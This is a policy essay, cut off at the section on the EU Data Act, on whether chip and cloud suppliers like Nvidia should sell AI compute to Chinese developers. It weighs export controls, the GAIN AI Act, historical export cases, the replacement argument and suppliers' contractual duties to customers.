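Former security officials from both parties say compute is crucial to America's lead over China in AI. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told a House committee that the shortage of advanced chips is the central bottleneck keeping China from overtaking the United States (*Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, 2026). He cited Lin Junyang, then a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, who put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, because of the gap in compute. Jon Finer, who held the equivalent post under Biden, told the same hearing that the lead in compute was America's most important remaining advantage in AI (*Written Statement of Jon Finer*, 2026). These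 judgments about the importance of compute don't measure how far restrictions have slowed Chinese developers.

The second premise is that the state has power over developers. Amodei objected that DeepSeek's researchers are "beholden to an authoritarian government", though he wrote that they seemed smart and curious and that he did not see them as adversaries. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work. In his second essay, Amodei writes that he most fears AI being used for autonomous weapons, surveillance that could read everyone's communications, personalized propaganda, and strategic advice to a government seeking power. He notes that China has already used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs. Pottinger adds nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, among other uses.

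Nvidia has said that the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Defenders of refusal can answer that a military doesn't need to buy chips if it can use a model that a civilian company trained. By the same reasoning, however, refusing chips to DeepSeek would not stop the Chinese military from using AI, since anyone can download an open model, including an American one.

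### What a supplier can foresee

Nvidia has known about the general risk since at least 2022, when it told investors that the US government saw a danger of its chips going to a "military end use" in China (filing quoted in Fox News, *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*). In February 2026, Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, nominated to lead the National Security Agency, told Congress that China was seeking AI chips to speed up its work on AI-enhanced weapons (Chalfant, 2026, *NSA pick warns of China pursuing AI chips for weapons*).

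Knowing which customer is dangerous is harder. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican, asked Jensen Huang whether he had ever wondered why Nvidia's business was growing so fast in Singapore. Huang answered that "knowing our customers' customers is harder to do", and McCormick asked whether he had even tried (Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Another Republican, John Kennedy, said that the data centers of Megaspeed, the Singaporean customer, mainly served companies that the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies. Huang told a different senator that nobody had raised red flags about Megaspeed with him (Scripps News' *'You sold out your country'*).

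Knowing that one customer is dangerous justifies refusing only that customer. To justify refusing every developer in a rival state, a supplier has to rely on the general risk and accept turning away many harmless customers because it can't identify the dangerous ones.

### From a ban to a duty

Amodei, Pottinger and Finer mostly ask governments to forbid sales. Someone can support a ban without thinking that suppliers must act as if it were already law, just as someone can support a higher tax without paying extra before it passes. People who argue that suppliers have a duty to refuse sales even without a ban appeal to prevention, complicity or loyalty, and these grounds have different consequences.

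Amodei argues that because chips are the bottleneck in AI development, withholding them keeps a dangerous technology from a dangerous government. A supplier that refuses an order for this reason achieves nothing if a competitor fills it.

If it is wrong to help arm a repressive government, it is still wrong when a competitor would have done it instead. Senator Elizabeth Warren came closest to this complicity argument at the hearing when she accused Huang of selling sensitive technology to "companies tied to China's military, for years", as quoted in CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*.

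Other senators appealed to loyalty. In the transcript Hendrix published, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, says that "profit will never come before patriotism" and that technology built for Americans must advance the American cause. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told Huang that he had sold out his country to keep the share price high. Loyalty to the United States is a strong reason for Nvidia to refuse sales, but it is no reason for ASML, since a Dutch company's loyalty would be to the Netherlands.

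Much of the hearing concerned smuggling, which suppliers must oppose even if they accept only a duty to obey the law. The appeals to loyalty go further, because a company can be disloyal without breaking any law.

### Arms sales and the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

Arms makers have long faced a similar question. Few people think an export license settles whether a company should sell rifles to a government that will use them against protesters. The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights state that a company's responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond complying with national law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bring the law on chip sales closer to the law on arms sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

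Unlike most weapons, a single processor can serve both a hospital and an intelligence agency. Refusing to sell a missile does bystanders almost no harm, whereas refusing to sell compute can deprive them of useful services. But one large order of chips could also contribute to many weapons at once. Pottinger asked the committee to imagine selling China the propulsion technology that makes American nuclear submarines quiet.

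In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large nine-axis milling machines that could shape ship propellers, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. Better-cut propellers make submarines quieter. The first four machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad and cost about $17 million. CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls against the communist bloc, barred the sale of such equipment, so both companies told their governments it was a much simpler type.

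An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, and the affair became public in 1987. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, although the parent company said it had known nothing about the deal. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred federal agencies from buying from their parent companies for the same period.

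The affair is often cited to show that a small commercial sale can do great military damage. It is weaker support for refusing legal sales, because this sale was illegal and the companies lied to get it approved. The damage is also uncertain. Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines were installed, and the Walker spy ring had already told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. Norwegian police later found that companies in other Western countries had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment. A refusal by Toshiba Machine alone might therefore have changed little, which matters for the argument from prevention but would not excuse the company under the argument from complicity.

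### Home customers first

A milder duty would let the supplier sell a rival developer only the chips that no customer at home wants. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made this duty law. Its House sponsor, Republican John Moolenaar, promised that no American company would be "put behind a foreign adversary buyer", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill aims to protect America’s leadership in AI chips*.

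The version of the GAIN AI Act offered as an amendment to the defense bill in September 2025 would have made it US policy to deny export licenses for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and to restrict weaker chips for as long as American buyers are waiting for them (Congressional Record, 2025). In November, a bipartisan group of six senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which dropped the outright denial and kept only the priority for American buyers.

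Suppose that Nvidia wanted to sell 50,000 data center chips to a Chinese developer under the November version. It would first have to publish a notice and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips. If an American cloud company asked for 20,000 and took material steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days, Nvidia would have to give it preference. To get a license for the other 30,000, Nvidia would then have to certify that:

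- it had no backlog of American orders for that chip, or for a comparable one that relied on similar production or supply;
- it could not reasonably foresee that the sale would create such a backlog, or cut production capacity for American customers, within 12 months;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

Without the certification, officials would have to deny the license. The requirement would also cover a Chinese company's subsidiaries in other countries. In return, the bill offered "trusted" American companies an exemption from some licenses for chips they owned and operated in countries not on the list of concern. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and meet security and ownership conditions.

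The backlog condition would probably have stopped the most sales. Different chips often need the same production lines, and TSMC's most advanced lines are full, so one overdue American order for a comparable chip could have held up an entire shipment to China.

Nvidia said the bill was trying "to solve a problem that does not exist", because the company never deprived American customers to serve anyone else, and argued that it would restrict competition worldwide in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'*). The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* reports that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill. They are among Nvidia's largest customers and would have been among the first served.

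The trade lawyer Thomas Howell made a fuller case against the bill in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. He argued that there was no shortage, that paperwork would delay deliveries to everyone, and that rationing chips which posed no security threat was protectionism. His first point looks weaker now, since by mid-2026 analysts were reporting that the whole industry was short of leading-edge capacity. The charge of protectionism is harder to answer. If a Chinese developer is too dangerous to supply, it is still too dangerous when no American wants the chips. Priority for home customers therefore needs a reason other than that danger, such as loyalty or the economic value of keeping American developers ahead.

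The January 2026 rule on H200s adopted part of the idea by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders.

### Anthropic's own interests and its ownership rule

Amodei's company, Anthropic, would gain from the policy he recommends. It competes with Chinese developers and needs enormous amounts of compute, which would be easier to get with fewer Chinese buyers. Critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder. But Amodei also has a competing interest, because Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes. Commercial interests are a reason to check both men's premises carefully, Huang's at least as much as Amodei's.

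Anthropic has also applied a version of the argument to its own sales. It did not offer its models in China, but Chinese companies could use them through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it does not serve, such as China. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore lost access, even though US law did not require Anthropic to refuse it. Anthropic's reasons resembled the second premise. It said the law in such countries can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the company operates, and it worried that these customers would use its models to improve their own.

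An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This is evidence that a company can refuse lawful business on these grounds and survive, but it is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because the rule also kept a valuable product from Anthropic's competitors. Refusing access to a model is also easier to reverse than refusing chips, since the company can reopen an account at any time.

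### Whether refusal lets companies make foreign policy

In September 2026 Warren said that Congress should set export policy through legislation rather than let "tech billionaires" decide it (Roll Call). She was objecting to Huang's efforts to loosen the controls, but the same principle seems to apply to an executive who wants to tighten them. If a president licensed H200 sales as part of a bargain with Beijing and Nvidia refused to ship any, the company would be imposing something close to an embargo against the elected government's wishes.

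Defenders of refusal can reply that a license permits a sale but does not require it. Selling for profit also affects the balance between states, so a company that does it can't claim to be staying out of foreign policy. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, as Eastland reports, and broke no law by doing so. A government that badly wants a particular sale can say so publicly and take responsibility for it.

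This reply works well for a small cloud company that turns down one customer, but it is less convincing for a supplier as dominant as Nvidia that turns away a whole country, because voters can't reverse that decision. Suppliers can't easily act together, either. If Nvidia and AMD agreed to refuse Chinese customers, they might violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to refuse a customer. So people who care mainly about prevention have good reason to focus on legislation, as Amodei does. Those who object to complicity can still ask each company to refuse on its own.

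### Whether refusal punishes developers for what their government does

An engineer in Hangzhou who trains a model to read X-rays did not choose her government and can't vote it out. If a supplier refuses every developer headquartered in China, she loses her compute because of what officials might do with other people's work or might one day force her to do.

Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression and have no say in what their government does. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, he says the aim is to prevent military dominance and that everyone should benefit from AI in science and medicine.

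His position implies that refusal is a precaution, not a punishment. Blood banks turn away donors who have recently visited places with malaria, without accusing them of anything, because they can't easily tell which donors are infected. Similarly, a supplier can think well of an engineer and still refuse her, because the risk comes from the state's power over her company. But a blood donor loses nothing by waiting a few months, while a developer may lose its business, so a supplier should have stronger evidence of danger when refusal would cause a larger loss.

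Amodei also doesn't explain how people in China would get the benefits he wants for them. Their developers would have no American chips, and Anthropic doesn't sell its models there.

If the danger lies in what governments can force developers to do, suppliers should assess that danger in every country. Amodei warns that even democracies could turn AI against their own citizens, and he admits that some of the safeguards against this are eroding. He still thinks democracies are much safer, because they normally have checks that keep their armies and intelligence services from being used at home. A supplier that accepts this reasoning should also be wary of friendly autocracies. Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, a fellow Democrat, wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security about the H200 and also objected to the bureau's approval of an estimated $1 billion of advanced chips for the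 United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, citing both countries' human rights records (Fox News).

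## The view that suppliers should keep selling to rival developers

People who hold this view agree with Dario Amodei that China is a rival and that the United States should lead in AI. But they expect Chinese developers who can't buy American chips to turn to Huawei, and they think that would help China more than the sales would. Jensen Huang has argued this for years. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, have used versions of the argument to defend H200 sales.

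### How sales could keep a rival dependent

Huang gave his fullest account in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* in December 2025. Part of it concerns CUDA, software that Nvidia has been developing for nearly 20 years and that other companies have built their products on. A developer whose training code runs on CUDA would have to rewrite and retest much of that code to use Huawei's chips. It has little reason to do so while it can buy from Nvidia, but once it has switched, having to do the same work again discourages it from coming back.

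Huang also worries about Chinese exports. He said Huawei had a billion phone users in China to itself while it was developing 5G equipment, which let it grow large enough to sell that equipment across the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. He expects China to do the same with AI if American companies leave its market, by building a complete set of chips, software and models at home and then exporting it.

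Huang described a "flywheel" in which sales around the world pay for research on the next generation of chips. Money that Chinese developers spend on Nvidia's chips also doesn't go to Huawei. Administration officials believed that sending China no American chips at all would help Huawei sell its own, according to Nellis, Freifeld and Martina of Reuters. Sacks and his colleagues went further and said that shipments would discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts to catch up. Matt Pottinger called that claim a "fantasy" in BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Kessler made the more modest claim that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted by Financial Express (2026).

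Huang thinks there is little time. He told CSIS that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30%. If China's industry started at a tenth the size of its competitors' and kept doubling while they grew by 25% a year, it would catch up in about five years, since (2 ÷ 1.25)⁵ ≈ 10.5. But few industries keep doubling for that long, and early growth from a small base is a poor predictor of later growth.

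### How many chips dependence would take

The number of chips sold matters a great deal to this argument. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), officials considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it enough to overwhelm Huawei. President Trump chose to allow sales of an older chip in limited numbers.

Defending the policy before Congress in July 2026, Kessler said there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). The low number may reassure people who worry about China's military, but it weakens the argument that sales keep Chinese buyers dependent on American suppliers, because a few chips will not take much business from Huawei.

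A defender of continued sales could propose a limited supply. Programmers can learn and test their code on a few thousand chips, while a leading training run may take 100,000, so a modest supply might keep engineers working in CUDA without giving them enough compute for the largest models. But a developer that has 10,000 Nvidia chips and enough work for 100,000 has to get its software running on other chips anyway, and after that the effort of switching no longer keeps it with Nvidia.

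The chips also have to be good. Huang told reporters in 2025 that Nvidia could not sell China degraded chips because "they won't accept that" (AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025)). He had recent evidence from the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to fit within earlier American limits. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift. Its summary of that quarter's earnings call attributes the low sales to geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

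Dependence is also hard to exploit. The United States gains leverage over a Chinese developer only if it can threaten to cut off supply, and each threat gives the developer another reason to switch suppliers. American officials have openly said that they want these sales to hold back Huawei. China's leaders know this and have limited H200 imports.

### Whose interest the sale serves

This argument doesn't imply that Nvidia owes Chinese developers anything. At CSIS, Huang said that keeping sensitive technology from adversaries comes first, followed by giving American companies first access to the best chips, and then competing for customers around the world.

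If Nvidia has a duty to sell for the main reason that Huang, Sacks and Kessler give, it owes that duty to the United States. Suppose that Huawei and every other Chinese chipmaker went bankrupt tomorrow. Alibaba would need Nvidia's chips more than ever, and any duty Nvidia owed it would become more pressing. But their main reason for selling would largely disappear, because the United States would no longer have a competitor to hold back.

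Under this argument, the supplier may stop selling whenever its home state's interest changes. It also has no reason to help a customer move to another system, since the sale is meant to prevent that. Suppliers in any state could make the same argument. ASML could defend selling machines to China on the grounds that the sales make Chinese factories depend on Dutch equipment, and Huawei could defend selling chips to American developers in the same way.

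Huang and the senators who accused him of disloyalty therefore both judge a sale by whether it makes the United States stronger. They disagree about what would happen if Nvidia refused to sell.

### What Nvidia gains

Senator John Kennedy skipped a meeting with Huang in December 2025 because he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on chip sales to China, AP reported. Nvidia has a lot to gain from those sales. Huang estimates that the Chinese market is worth about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, so at that pace full access to China might raise its revenue by about 11%.

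A company can profit from a policy that is also good for its country. But Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether it is used to help design a weapon or to recommend products to shoppers, and that difference matters greatly to the United States. Nvidia also benefits when any customer depends on CUDA, including American customers who might prefer more choice.

The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research is the easiest to check. In the quarter before, Nvidia had adjusted operating expenses of $8.2 billion, including research, and operating income of $64 billion. It could have spent several times as much on research without selling any chips in China. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can often sell a chip to another customer instead of Tencent. The research argument would be stronger in a slump, when Nvidia had unsold chips and less profit.

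The government also has a financial interest. When Trump allowed the H200 sales, he said the government would collect a 25% fee on them, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

### If one supplier refuses, another may sell

Another common defense of selling is that the customer will get its chips anyway. This replacement argument responds to the objection that the sale helps a rival, but it doesn't give the supplier a reason to want the business.

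Suppose that Nvidia refuses an order for 100,000 chips and that rival suppliers can replace 60,000 of them. The refusal removes

100,000 − 60,000 = 40,000 chips.

In general, a refusal reduces supply by the number of units refused × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share that other suppliers replace. In this example, *r* is 0.6. A refusal achieves nothing only if *r* is 1. For a product with no substitute, such as ASML's EUV machines, *r* is close to 0.

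This calculation assumes that all chips are equally good. If each replacement does only 60% of the work of an Nvidia chip, then 60,000 replacements do the work of 36,000 Nvidia chips, and the refusal to sell removes the equivalent of 64,000.

The value of *r* also depends on which suppliers refuse. If only Nvidia refuses, AMD can sell its MI325X under the same rule, and *r* may be high. If every American company refuses, the customer has to rely mainly on Chinese chipmakers, which may have no chips to spare. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a developer that buys 60,000 of them replaces most of its order by taking chips from other Chinese buyers, so China as a whole replaces none of it.

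*China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* (Zafar) reports that Kessler told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited findings that three foreign companies, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, had made critical components of Huawei's flagship chip, the 910C. American controls can reach all three, so better enforcement would lower *r*.

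The replacement argument is stronger when combined with the argument about Huawei's income. Suppose Huawei makes the 60,000 replacement chips and uses the money to expand, so that it produces 10,000 more chips a year than it otherwise would have. After four years, those extra chips make up for the 40,000 that the refusal removed, and from then on China has more chips than if Nvidia had filled the order.

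Whether that is a bad trade depends on when compute will matter most. Someone who expects very powerful AI as soon as Amodei does would gladly accept a disadvantage that comes four years later, while someone who expects decades of competition might prefer to sell.

### Glover on "someone else will do it"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, arguing that someone else would if he didn't. Another is the same defense of British arms sales to South Africa.

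Glover considered the excuse mainly from the point of view of someone who judges actions by their consequences. Such a person has to accept it when the outcome really would be the same, because refusing would then do no good. But Glover thought the excuse works less often than people suppose, because they forget side effects such as the encouragement that one person's refusal gives to others. In the example with 100,000 chips, the excuse covers at most the 60,000 that others would have supplied, so the seller still has to justify the other 40,000.

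People also say that their own contribution is too small to matter, and Glover answered this with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each one instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans apiece. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even though nobody could detect any one theft. If 20 cloud companies each rent 5,000 chips to a dangerous project, none of them can excuse itself on the grounds that the project would hardly have missed its 5,000.

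Glover also discussed Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. A supplier who feels this way will refuse even when *r* is 1, as people who object to complicity do. Glover was wary of this attitude because it can put a person's own moral purity ahead of what happens to everyone else.

### Control Data and the Cyber 76

American computer makers had a similar argument with their government during the Cold War. Control Data, a Minnesota company that built some of the world's fastest computers, had sold machines to the Soviet bloc's nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. In 1973 it signed a ten-year cooperation agreement with the Soviet government. William Norris, its founder and chief executive, defended this trade throughout the decade, arguing that the Soviets could get computers from other countries or build their own, and that Americans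 could learn from Soviet science in return.

The company then applied to sell the Soviet Union a Cyber 76, one of its most powerful machines, for about $13 million. The Soviets said they wanted it for weather forecasting. Defense officials and members of Congress objected that it could also help design nuclear weapons or break codes, and in 1977 the Carter administration refused the license.

Norris's argument about other suppliers was reasonable for ordinary computers, which British and French companies also made, but much weaker for the Cyber 76. Soviet laboratories relied on the BESM-6, which performed about a million operations a second, and the Cyber 76 was roughly ten times as fast. Its closest competitor, the Cray-1, was also American, so the same officials could block that sale too. The argument is usually weakest for the best machines, which are the ones governments most want to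 control.

Soviet computing came to depend on American technology largely through copying, even though American companies sold the Soviets little. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to base their main line of computers on copies of IBM's System/360, so that they could use the software written for it. Many historians think this decision held Soviet computer design back, which fits Huang's belief that a rival who builds on American technology tends to stay behind.

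### What happened to the H200 licenses

After Trump permitted H200 sales to China in December 2025, Nvidia told Chinese customers it hoped to start shipping by mid-February. It planned a first batch of 40,000 to 80,000 chips, according to Reuters. On February 24 a Commerce Department official told a House committee that the company had not sold any (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)).

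The department licensed chips much faster than suppliers shipped them. By May it had approved 879,000 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that applicants had requested, according to records described in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent could receive 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In July Kessler still described exports as "minimal" (The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*).

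Sales picked up in the quarter to October 25, when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2% of the company's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Financial Express reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia can't have counted most of those 600,000 as sales that quarter, because $2.4 billion spread across them would be only $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the price.

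On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The timing suggests possible reasons. Huang had resigned five days earlier, after admitting to an affair with the former Megaspeed executive at the center of the spying allegations. The government had released its remote-access rule the day before. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators (AFP's *Nvidia says no longer shipping 'Hopper' AI chips to China*). The board reinstated Huang on November 23 after Trump lobbied its members, as Lau and colleagues recount, but news reports in early December still described the sales as stopped.

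The applications for 3.4 million chips are some evidence for Huang's view, because they suggest that Chinese companies still wanted American hardware when they could buy Huawei's. But a company short of compute will ask for any chips it can get, whether or not it depends on CUDA. The sales also don't show whether American chips weaken Huawei. Sales were substantial for only about one quarter, while developers take years to settle on a programming system and chipmakers take years to build factories. Measuring the effect would also require knowing how much Huawei would have sold without the American sales.

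The episode shows that an American license isn't enough to create dependence. Beijing also has to let the chips in, and the supplier has to keep shipping them. Chandy Ye, a lawyer who spoke to AFP, expected Nvidia's halt to have little practical effect because Chinese authorities had been steering companies away from the H200 since January.

If sales to China make the United States stronger, as Huang argues, then Nvidia weakened the country by halting them. The company has not explained why it did so. A Chinese developer that had just moved its work onto H200s now has good reason to make sure its next model can run on Huawei's chips, even if Nvidia starts selling again.

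## The view that suppliers owe customers neutral and dependable service

Some people judge a supplier mainly by how it treats its customers, whatever their nationality. They would say Nvidia may have wronged its Chinese buyers when it stopped shipping H200s, because those buyers had adapted their software to its chips and planned on getting more.

People who hold this view start from the customer's reliance on the supplier. A supplier advertises its service, offers discounts for long commitments and encourages customers to build on tools that work only with its own products. The longer a customer stays, the harder it is to leave. If the supplier then stops without warning, the customer suffers a loss that the supplier's encouragement made possible. The customer's nationality makes no difference, because a Chinese developer that spent a year writing CUDA code loses as much work as a French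 one would.

Customers' reliance on a supplier is a better reason for it to keep serving them than for it to treat all customers equally. A developer that Nvidia has never supplied hasn't relied on it. Defenders of this view therefore need another reason why a supplier must accept new customers from a rival state on the same terms as everyone else. They usually argue that the supplier controls something people can't do without.

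### What suppliers have promised

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the view its best-known slogan in February 2017, when he called on technology companies to act as a "neutral Digital Switzerland". His proposal in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) was about cybersecurity. Companies would protect customers everywhere, help no one attack customers anywhere, and give security patches to all users. He did not promise to keep selling to anyone. The slogan soon took on a broader meaning. According to Internet Governance Project's *Searching for that neutral digital Switzerland* (2017), the idea that reached the press was of companies looking out for their customers whatever governments demand.

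In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and the chip designer Arm, turned Smith's proposal into a pledge called the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, according to the group's *Signing pledge to fight cyberattacks, 34 leading companies promise equal protection* (2018). The signatories promise to try to protect every user from cyberattacks, wherever the user is and whatever the attacker's motive. They also promise to protect products against tampering and not to help governments with cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises". The pledge covers a Chinese developer while it is a customer, but doesn't oblige any signatory to keep serving it.

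In April 2025, Microsoft promised to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. European governments were worried at the time that Washington might order American companies to cut them off. If Microsoft loses in court, European partners can take over, using backup copies of its code stored in Switzerland. A year later, *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) reported that the promise to go to court had become legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

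Private companies, including European AI developers, don't get that binding promise. The promise also concerns orders to suspend "cloud operations in Europe", and Microsoft could argue that it doesn't cover an order to drop one customer. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm of independent analysts, points out that going to court helps only if the US government obeys the ruling.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, took a more technical approach by opening a separate European cloud in January 2026. Only EU residents operate it, and it could keep running indefinitely if it lost contact with the rest of the world, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. In the contract terms for this cloud, AWS (2025) promises to give 12 months' notice before closing it, unless the law requires closure sooner, and to challenge government data demands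 that conflict with EU law. InfoQ (2026) questions whether any American-owned cloud can keep European data from US authorities. Without new American chips, a disconnected data center would also fall behind within a few years.

Google offers European customers a cloud called S3NS, which it developed with the French defense company Thales. Manfra (2025), a Google Cloud vice president, writes that Google was the first company to waive exit fees for customers who stop using its cloud.

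These companies therefore make their promises about supply mainly to customers in allied countries. None has promised to fight an American order to stop serving a Chinese developer.

### Why the law seldom requires suppliers to serve everyone

Some businesses have a legal duty to serve. English judges long ago required innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers of goods to take anyone who could pay a reasonable price, because a stranded traveler had no other option. American law later put similar duties on railroads and telephone companies. Lawyers call such a business a common carrier. It may refuse dangerous cargo, but it can't refuse a customer because of who the customer is.

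A business generally becomes a common carrier when a law or regulator makes it one, or when it offers to serve everyone alike. Cloud companies, however, negotiate prices with large customers and reserve the right to drop anybody. In January 2025 a US appeals court held that broadband providers fall outside the common-carrier rules for telephone companies, and a company that rents out processors is even less like a telephone company.

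Antitrust law offers another route. Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a monopolist may have to share something its competitors can't do without. In 1983, when the telephone company MCI sued AT&T for access to its local networks, a US appeals court set out four things that a plaintiff has to show:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor can't reasonably build its own.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor access.
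4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

ASML's EUV machines easily meet the first two conditions. But ASML doesn't make chips, so a chipmaker it turns away is a customer, not a competitor. Google does compete with developers who rent its compute, but those developers can rent from Amazon or Microsoft instead.

The US Supreme Court remarked in 2004 that it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine, under which a company must share a facility its competitors need, and American companies are mostly free to choose their customers. European courts have been more willing to order access. In February 2025, in a case about Google's software for cars, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed its test for platforms that a dominant company built for others to use. A company can still defend a refusal by showing an objective justification, and courts are unlikely to order a sale that export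 law forbids.

These doctrines still support part of the moral argument. Lawmakers imposed duties to serve where customers had few alternatives and a refusal could ruin them, and buyers of advanced compute are often in that position. It is up to legislatures to decide whether compute should be treated like a railroad, and so far they have mostly given suppliers more reasons to refuse customers.

### What a contract gives a customer who loses service

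Without a general duty to serve, a customer has to rely on its contract. AWS and Google Cloud publish standard terms, although large customers often negotiate their own. The table compares the June 2026 AWS agreement (AWS 2026) with Google's terms. Google's suspension and refund clauses are from Google Cloud (2025), and its other clauses are from a slightly older version.

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
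|---|---|---|
| Suspension for a breach | At once, on notice, for any material breach | After 24 hours if the customer hasn't corrected a breach of the use policy; at once for some breaches, including export violations |
| Suspension for legal reasons | At once, if the customer's use could expose AWS or others to liability | At once, if Google reasonably believes the law requires it |
| Ending the contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
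| Ending it for legal reasons | At once, on notice, to comply with the law or a government's request | At once, on written notice, if Google reasonably believes that service would break the law |
| Retrieving data afterward | 30 days, but not if AWS ended the contract for cause or for legal reasons | Access ends with the contract unless the terms or order form provide otherwise |
| Money | The customer owes fees up to the end date | All fees fall due; refunds for billing errors come only as credit |
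| Most the supplier will pay in damages | Usually the last 12 months' fees | Usually the last 12 months' fees |

Both companies promise 12 months' notice before they discontinue an important feature, such as a database tool, with exceptions for legal reasons. But they can close a customer's whole account with only a month's notice. Because they don't need a reason to end a contract, either company could also drop a developer for being Chinese and never say so.

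AWS may end a contract to comply with a government's "requests" as well as with the law, so an official might only need to ask. Microsoft, by contrast, has promised European governments that it will fight even a formal order.

Both companies also exclude lost profits, so the damages cap is less generous than it looks. AWS's agreement excuses both sides from liability for failures caused by embargoes or government orders. A developer that loses its compute because of an export rule would probably recover nothing under these terms. Credit for a past billing error is also of little use to a customer whose account has been closed.

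Google can now end its agreement with a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's material breach can't be fixed, according to *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas detected the change on September 3. Under the wording it reproduces, the customer has no matching right and must still give Google 30 days to fix a breach.

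### Switching under the EU Data Act

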